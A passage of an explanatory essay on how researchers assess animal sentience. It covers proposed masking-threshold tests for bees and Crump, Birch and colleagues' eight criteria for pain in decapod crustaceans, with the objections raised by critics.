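Each additional task in which performance changes at 50 ms makes coincidence less likely, because the tasks make different demands. A critic could easily explain the cueing result alone by signal strength, since 60 ms might be just long enough for the bee to learn that rule. But if only signal strength mattered, an easy task might need 30 ms and a hard one 90 ms, and performance might improve gradually in both. The critic would also have to explain why trace conditioning and reversal learning change at 50 ms too.

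A rival explanation is that the signal from the eyes and early visual processing jumps sharply in strength at 50 ms. Every task that needed a strong signal would then improve at once. More visual tasks would not rule this out, because they all depend on the same eyes and early processing. Simple learning below the threshold would prove that some information gets through, but it would not rule out a jump either. Recordings from the bee's visual system could test for one, so a convincing behavioural result might still need neural evidence.

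The choice of tasks also matters. The 2021 commentary also listed metacognition (an animal's ability to monitor its own knowledge or confidence) and the interpretation of three-dimensional scenes. If Michel is right that trace conditioning does not require consciousness in humans, finding the threshold in that task would provide little evidence about consciousness in bees.

Even the human threshold is controversial. As the review *New methods, old questions* explains, researchers who use a subjective threshold count perception as unconscious if people report no awareness but still discriminate stimuli better than chance. Those who use an objective threshold treat the same performance as a sign of awareness. By the objective threshold, the influence of the 17 ms star might suggest that people had faintly seen it. Experimenters would also have to infer an animal's subjective threshold from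 performance alone.

Crump and Birch admit that the programme would be "a daunting empirical challenge". Researchers would need several suitable tasks, a form of masking that suits the animal's eyes, and enough trials to find the threshold in each task. Dell and colleagues took between 52 and 106 days to train rats for a single masking task.

Some animals may have too few abilities to test, which is a more basic limitation. The approach might work for octopuses or bees, but perhaps not for snails, earthworms or sea slugs. If a snail can't do the tasks, that isn't evidence either way, because we do not know whether consciousness requires these abilities or only our tests do.

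### Has anyone tried it?

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind outside primates, and even the macaque study did not look for a single threshold across a wide range of abilities. In January 2026, Tamietto, Orsenigo and Chittka's *Bees, blindsight, and consciousness* still described the cueing task as one that researchers could adapt for bees. It also suggested testing confidence, for instance by letting bees opt out of a difficult choice or vary how much reward they bet on being right. If a bee chose accurately but showed no confidence, its behaviour would resemble human blindsight.

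Crump and Birch have an indirect reason for optimism about bees. People with blindsight tend to be poor at combining information from different senses and at applying what they learn in new situations. Bees are good at both, so their vision seems unlike blindsight. However, this evidence doesn't come from comparing conscious with unconscious perception in bees.

Other recent bee experiments address different questions. Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Duration discrimination in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris*, trained bees to distinguish flashes of half a second or a second from flashes of 2.5 or 5 seconds. This shows that bees can learn about the duration of a flash, but even the half-second flash lasted ten times as long as the threshold Crump and Birch imagined. Birch's own project studied pain-related behaviour in insects, according to CORDIS's *A framework for animal sentience*.

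In July 2026 Wang Fang, in *蜜蜂拥有内心世界* ("Bees have an inner world"), reported an experiment that separated wanting from liking in bumblebees. Dopamine made the bees more eager to feed, while endocannabinoids made them extend their tongues more often after feeding, which the researchers interpret as a sign of liking. Birch said no one had separated the two in bees before. The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs replied that the experiment did not establish pleasure in the human sense. A masking test would not establish that either, but it would provide a contrast between conscious and unconscious processing, which the bee evidence still lacks.

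### How each kind of evidence could help or undermine the other

If the behavioural work succeeded, neuroscientists would have a response that animals can make only when a stimulus is above the threshold, which the crow experiment lacked. They could record the brain activity behind that response and compare it with the activity behind human reports. Comparisons between distant species might also help to separate the basis of an experience from its causes and effects. For example, if some animals could make such reports without global broadcasting in their brains, that would be evidence against global workspace theory. Researchers could then use the theories that survived such tests to choose new behaviours to look for.

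Crump and Birch also describe a "darker future" in which neuroscientists spend years recording the activity behind a supposed report, and then someone shows that subliminal stimuli can produce the same response. The recordings would still be accurate, but neuroscientists could no longer use them to identify a neural correlate of consciousness.

Neural evidence could similarly undermine behavioural work. In humans, conscious vision seems to involve recurrent processing, in which later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones. Suppose an animal showed the same threshold in many tasks but had only feedforward processing, in which signals never travel back. We might have discovered conscious perception without recurrent processing, or two kinds of unconscious processing that only resemble the human contrast between conscious and unconscious perception. Crump and Birch think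 it would be hard, but not necessarily impossible, to tell which, since the rest of the evidence might favour one answer.

This seems to qualify their claim that a shared threshold would be convincing even without similar brains. Researchers would not first have to show that the brains are similar, but a large enough difference could still weaken the case. Deciding which differences matter also takes some theory. A lack of recurrent processing is worrying because several theories give it an important role in consciousness, but the lack of a layered cortex is less clearly relevant.

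The feedforward case looks unlikely for bees. Tamietto and colleagues describe dense feedback loops between the visual areas and the central brain of insects, and suggest these might make visual information widely available. Nobody knows whether the loops behave differently when a bee sees a stimulus above or below some threshold, because nobody has found the threshold.

Crump and Birch therefore want their coordinated programme to replace lists of indicators that researchers compile after the fact. They accept that this may be impractical within a single study and propose the programme as an aim for the whole field. Researchers could mask the grey square in the crow experiment and check whether the birds still respond as if they had seen it. They could also record from the macaque visual system during the cueing task to see whether the signal strengthens sharply at the point where behaviour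 changes.

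## How eight criteria combine evidence from nerves, brains and behaviour

In *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (2022), Crump and Birch, with Heather Browning, Alexandra Schnell and Charlotte Burn, set out eight criteria for sentience, with a focus on pain, and applied them to crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps. They published this list in the same year that Crump and Birch objected to "post hoc lists" of indicators. The criteria had first appeared in *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (2021), a report by Birch and colleagues to the UK government. The government then added decapods to the bill that became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

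As Crump and colleagues stress in their reply to commentators, the list sums up existing evidence and does not set an agenda for new research, so it had to use the kinds of experiment that researchers had already done. That explains how the same people could write both papers, but the weakness Crump and Birch saw in lists remains, because if nobody has tested whether an indicator depends on sentience, listing it with seven others does not test that.

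### The eight criteria

The first four criteria are neurobiological and the last four are behavioural.

1. Nociceptors: the animal has receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. Integrative brain regions: parts of its brain combine information from different senses.
3. Connecting pathways: nerves link the nociceptors to those brain regions.
4. Drug effects: painkillers, anti-anxiety drugs or the animal's own neurotransmitters change its response to harm in the way we would expect if they changed how bad it felt.
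5. Motivational trade-offs: it weighs harm against reward.
6. Flexible self-protection: it tends, guards or rubs the injured part of its body in ways that go beyond a reflex.
7. Associative learning: it learns to link harm with something neutral, or learns new ways to avoid harm.
8. Painkiller-seeking: when injured, it learns to take painkillers, prefers places where it can get them, or puts them ahead of needs such as food.

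The list revises seven criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics drew up in 1991. Crump and colleagues thought some of the older criteria were too narrow and others too easy to meet. One required opioid receptors, although an invertebrate might control pain with other chemicals. Another required an animal to respond to injury as a human does, which a simple reflex could satisfy.

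### From the nociceptor to the brain

Nociceptors are weak evidence on their own because an animal could detect harm without feeling anything. Crump and colleagues include them among the eight criteria because they are part of the mechanism behind human pain. They compare nociceptors to eyes, which make conscious vision more likely but don't prove it.

Integrative brain regions count as evidence because researchers widely accept that consciousness in mammals depends on regions that combine information from many sources, although they dispute which parts of the human brain matter. In true crabs, the best candidate for such a region is the hemiellipsoid body, which is probably related to a learning centre in the insect brain. Maza and colleagues repeatedly showed crabs a threatening visual stimulus until the crabs stopped trying to escape and activity in their hemiellipsoid bodies died down.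 When the researchers changed the background, the escape attempts and the brain activity returned. Crayfish and lobsters have smaller hemiellipsoid bodies but seem to integrate much of their information in the accessory lobe.

An animal could have both nociceptors and an integrative brain region but still deal with injuries through local reflexes. A pathway connecting the two would show that information about harm reaches the region where the animal combines it with other information. Nobody has traced such a pathway in decapods. A connection is plausible because their other senses usually connect to these regions, but Crump and colleagues have only low confidence that it exists.

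A complete pathway would still not show that the animal feels anything. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework for animal sentience*, note that unconscious people meet all four neurobiological criteria. This shows that the same anatomy can be present with or without experience. It isn't quite a counterexample, because the criteria concern the capacity to feel, which someone under anaesthetic still has.

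### Trade-offs in hermit crabs

A fixed reflex does not depend on what the animal stands to gain or lose. If an animal puts up with more harm to keep something valuable, its nervous system must somehow combine information about the harm and the reward. Crump and colleagues look for trade-offs that suggest a common measure of value. It is not enough for one stimulus to inhibit a reflex, which happens even in sea anemones.

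The best-known decapod experiments are on hermit crabs, which live in empty shells and prefer some types to others. Appel and Elwood gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells, increasing the voltage until the crabs left. On average, crabs left a preferred shell at 17.7 volts and a less preferred one at 15.0 volts. This looks like a trade-off between avoiding shocks and keeping a good home.

Appel and Elwood reported P = 0.0465 from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, which counts differences in either direction, would have given P = 0.093, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A second study, with a constant 8-volt shock, found that crabs were significantly less likely to leave the better shells. But the two types of shell have different shapes, so the crabs may not have received the same shock.

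Magee and Elwood tried to avoid this problem by changing the smell of the water instead of the shell. A crab should be more reluctant to leave its shell if it smells a predator. However, the predator's smell made no difference to the voltage at which crabs left. It did make them more likely to stay in their shells throughout, but so did a very concentrated smell of mussel, a potential food. The crabs might become less active around any strong smell. Crump and colleagues call this an unsuccessful conceptual replication (a test of the same idea by a different method). They have only medium confidence that hermit crabs make trade-offs.

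Even if an animal showed a clear trade-off, researchers could disagree about the mechanism. One commentator suggested that intense pain might stop an animal from attending to its other needs, without the animal comparing them on a common measure of value. Crump and colleagues accept that the hermit crab results fit either account, but think that both accounts involve central processing.

### Wounds in true crabs

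Wound-tending adds a different kind of information, because the animal has to direct its behaviour at the right part of its body. The evidence for wound-tending is better. When Elwood and colleagues put acetic acid on shore crabs' mouths, the crabs scratched at their mouths with their claws. Crabs with acid on one eye kept that eye withdrawn for longer than the other, but some of the acid probably ran down to the mouth, which made the results harder to interpret.

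McCambridge and colleagues found that edible crabs touched the wound more often when the researchers had pulled off a claw than when the crabs had shed it themselves. Some of the crabs whose claws were pulled off also shielded the wound with the remaining claw, although the team did not count how often. In another study, Dyuizen and colleagues injected the irritant formalin into one claw. The crabs rubbed the injected claw with the other one much more often than crabs injected with salt water did, and favoured the uninjured claw when walking.

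Crump and colleagues find none of these studies fully convincing on its own, but together the studies give them very high confidence that true crabs protect themselves flexibly. This doesn't establish that the crabs feel pain, since Fischer and colleagues cite evidence of flexible self-protection in decerebrate rats, which lack a working forebrain and which most researchers presume are unconscious.

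### Counting the criteria

For each criterion, Crump and colleagues rate their confidence that a group of animals meets it. "Very high" means there is no reasonable doubt, and "high" means they are convinced but some doubt remains. "Medium" means they have concerns about the quality of the evidence. "Low" and "very low" mean there is little good evidence either way, not that the animals probably fail the criterion. Only "high" and "very high" ratings count towards the overall grade.

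| Criteria met | Evidence of sentience | What Crump and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Very strong | Protect the animals; no urgent need for more research |
| 5–6 | Strong | Treat them as sentient in animal welfare law |
| 3–4 | Substantial | Consider protection, especially if close relatives have stronger evidence |
| 2 | Some | Do not rule sentience out |
| 0–1 | Unknown or unlikely | "Unknown" if evidence is missing; "unlikely" if good studies show that the other indicators are absent |

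The next table gives their ratings for decapods, from very high (VH) through high (H), medium (M) and low (L) to very low (VL). The bottom row applies the scale to the ratings.

| Criterion | True crabs | Hermit crabs and relatives | Crayfish and clawed lobsters | Spiny lobsters | Caridean shrimps | Penaeid shrimps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | H | H | H | H | H | H |
| Integrative brain regions | VH | VH | VH | VH | VH | L |
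| Connecting pathways | L | L | L | L | L | L |
| Drug effects | VH | L | VH | L | M | M |
| Trade-offs | L | M | L | L | L | L |
| Self-protection | VH | H | L | L | M | L |
| Learning | H | L | M | M | L | L |
| Painkiller-seeking | VL | VL | VL | VL | VL | VL |
| **Total met** | **5: strong** | **3: substantial** | **3: substantial** | **2: some** | **2: some** | **1: unknown** |

True crabs get three of their five points from the neurobiological criteria and two from the behavioural ones. The drug evidence is mixed in places. Morphine reduced one species' defensive response to shocks, but left another species limp and unable to move normally. The evidence about serotonin, a chemical involved in mood and anxiety in humans, is more consistent. For example, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin removed striped shore crabs' preference for the dark.

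In the best learning experiment, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues gave crabs electric shocks in a light chamber. A day later, these crabs took longer to go back in than crabs that had received identical shocks in the dark. The control group matters because shocks alone might make any crab less willing to explore. Magee and Elwood tested whether shore crabs would avoid a shelter where they had been shocked and found no significant effect: 36 of 66 chose the safe shelter.

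Penaeid shrimps, which include commercially farmed species, meet only the criterion for nociceptors. Workers on shrimp farms remove one or both eyestalks from breeding females. In one experiment, shrimps swam less erratically after the removal if they had received the anaesthetic lidocaine. Comstock (2022), in *Pain in Pleocyemata, but not in Dendrobranchiata?*, points out that such chemicals may reduce alertness in general rather than pain in particular. Crump and colleagues make a similar point and have only medium confidence in the drug evidence.

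The evidence is stronger for crabs than for penaeid shrimps largely because crabs have been studied more. Crump and colleagues have not found convincing evidence that any decapod group fails any criterion. They say that researchers should generalise from well-studied species to their relatives, as they do from laboratory rats to other mammals. In their conclusion, they describe the evidence for caridean shrimps as "substantial", although on their own scale the ratings support only "some".

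### Where the two kinds of evidence meet

The rating for nociceptors depends partly on behaviour, because direct recordings from nerves are inconclusive. Puri and Faulkes found that nerves in crayfish antennae did not respond consistently to acid or alkali. The nerves did respond to very hot water, but they did not test milder heat, so the response might have come from ordinary temperature receptors. Decapods also have genes for proteins that other animals use to detect harm, although the same protein can do different jobs in different species. Crump and colleagues reach "high" confidence by combining this evidence with the presence of nociceptors in insects and the way decapods behave when injured. The inference is reasonable, but the same behaviour may then count again under the criteria for self-protection or learning.

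Neural evidence can also count against a behavioural interpretation. Fossat and colleagues stressed crayfish with electric fields and then let them explore a maze with light and dark arms. The stressed crayfish avoided the light and had more serotonin in their brains. Injecting serotonin made unstressed crayfish avoid the light too, while an anti-anxiety drug made stressed ones explore it again. Crump and colleagues treat this as compelling evidence for drug effects.

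Crump and colleagues do not find the experiment compelling as evidence of a trade-off, even though the crayfish tolerated less danger when stressed, because a simple mechanism might produce the same behaviour. The nematode *C. elegans* tolerates more danger when it is hungry, and Ghosh and colleagues traced this to a specific interneuron, a nerve cell that connects other nerve cells. Crayfish may not use such a simple mechanism, but the worm finding shows that the behaviour could occur without a central system for comparing needs.

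Under the ratings, an animal can reach "substantial evidence" without meeting any behavioural criterion. Crayfish and clawed lobsters reach that rating with nociceptors, integrative brain regions and drug effects alone. Researchers often measure drug effects through behaviour, so the case is not purely anatomical. But the scale does not require both kinds of evidence, which is surprising because Crump and Birch argue so strongly that each needs the other.

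### The nematode problem

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine used the worm *C. elegans* to challenge the scale. In *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience*, Irvine (2022) argues that the worm meets the criteria for nociceptors, drug effects and associative learning. That would count as "substantial evidence" of sentience, the same grade as a lobster. Irvine thinks the worm probably isn't sentient, because it fails many of the other criteria, including the one for integrative brain regions.

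Crump and colleagues reply that the scale is a rule of thumb, which people may depart from if they give a reason, as Irvine has. The biologist Meghan Barrett strengthens that reason in a forum comment. Researchers have mapped all the connections between the worm's neurons, so its failure on integration is evidence of absence, whereas most gaps in the decapod table only reflect a lack of research.

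The worm may not really fail on integration, since it must combine information about hunger and danger somewhere. But if Irvine is right, integration matters much more than the count suggests, because it is the main difference between the worm and the lobster, yet it earns only one point, the same as nociceptors. The scale would be easier to defend if no animal could reach "substantial evidence" without integration.

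Irvine also argues that the criteria overlap. An animal with a pathway from nociceptors to integrative brain regions must have both. Animals with nociceptors also always seem to have chemicals that dampen their responses to harm, so they may automatically meet a weak version of the drug criterion. The test for painkiller-seeking largely repeats the tests for learning and trade-offs, with a drug as the reward. Irvine would prioritise research on trade-offs, because a convincing result would indirectly support several other criteria.

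Crump and colleagues accept that the criteria are not fully independent, but they prefer a longer list because a neglected species is then more likely to have been studied for at least some of them. They also point out that the drug evidence from crayfish goes beyond a general dampening of reflexes. That is a fair defence of the crayfish rating, but meeting five overlapping criteria is still weaker evidence than meeting five independent ones.

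### Weights and thresholds

Several commentators wanted numerical weights, so that strong indicators would count for more than weak ones. Crump and colleagues agree that the criteria are unequal. They think painkiller-seeking would be compelling on its own, while nociceptors could only be a small part of the case. But the commentators disagreed about which criteria deserve the most weight, with some favouring learning and others brain organisation or painkiller-seeking. Even if everyone agreed on the order, nobody would know how many times stronger one criterion is than another.

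This is a good reason not to assign precise weights, but giving every criterion one point is also a weighting, and no less arbitrary. Crump and colleagues partly avoid the problem by telling people to consider the evidence as a whole as well as the count. The simple scale remains useful as long as lawmakers do that.

Fischer and colleagues defend the threshold of five criteria with a historical comparison. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to birds, with exceptions for research and farming. They estimate that birds would have met only three of the eight criteria on the evidence available in 1969. They argue that if that decision was right, five is a demanding enough standard for some legal protection. They note that two insect orders now meet six criteria, one containing cockroaches and termites and the other flies and mosquitoes.

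As vertebrates, birds are more closely related to mammals than insects are. This kinship was a reason to think birds sentient, but neither the comparison nor the eight criteria take it into account. Fischer and colleagues' argument also concerns when to take precautions, and they say that "strong evidence" need not mean that sentience is more likely than not.

### Could an unconscious animal meet them all?

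The philosopher Patrick Butlin made a more basic objection. The criteria refer to abilities that go with sentience in humans, but other animals might have the same abilities without it. A sceptic could therefore accept every rating in the table and still suspend judgement about whether the animals are sentient. Butlin wanted the criteria to require a contrast between felt and unfelt states, which Crump and colleagues left to future research.

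Crump and colleagues concede that evolution could have produced an unconscious mechanism for any single ability, but they think that the more abilities an animal has, the less likely it is that unconscious mechanisms account for them all. This argument is sound only to the extent that the abilities are independent, so Irvine's point about overlap strengthens Butlin's objection.

Marian Dawkins, who studies animal behaviour, starts from what humans can do unconsciously. Dawkins (2022) argues in *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines and the difficulty of knowing which animals are sentient* that many complex behaviours occur without sentience, and that simple machines could easily meet all eight criteria. Animals might be like us when we act unconsciously.

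Crump and colleagues answer that they have found no evidence of people unconsciously weighing injury against reward, tending wounds flexibly or seeking painkillers in sophisticated ways. They have also found no evidence of unconscious learning beyond classical conditioning, in which a person learns to associate one stimulus with another. They offer to tighten the learning criterion to exclude the simplest form of this conditioning, in which the two stimuli overlap in time. Their reply counts somewhat against Dawkins's position, but its strength depends on how hard researchers have looked for unconscious cases, and it would be difficult to test whether someone can tend a wound without feeling it.

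The biologist Michael Levin suggested extending a framework like this to artificial intelligence and extraterrestrial life. Crump and colleagues welcomed the idea but warned that their reasons for choosing the criteria may not hold outside evolved biological systems. Researchers would have to reassess each criterion for AI and change or replace some.

### Octopuses, squid and nautiluses

The same five authors, led by Schnell, returned to cephalopods in *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026). They have high or very high confidence that octopuses and cuttlefish meet six criteria, squid five and nautiluses one. As with decapods, the evidence on the remaining criteria is insufficient, and they are not confident that any group fails one.

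Two of the grades are lower than expected. The 2021 report found "very strong" evidence for octopuses, but the reassessment calls it "strong". It calls the evidence for squid "substantial", although five criteria would earn "strong" on the 2022 scale. The abstract gives no reason for the squid grade. The authors allow departures from the scale with an explanation. An explanation matters here because the 2022 paper says that animals with "strong" evidence should count as sentient in welfare law, but only that it "might still be reasonable" to include those with "substantial" evidence.
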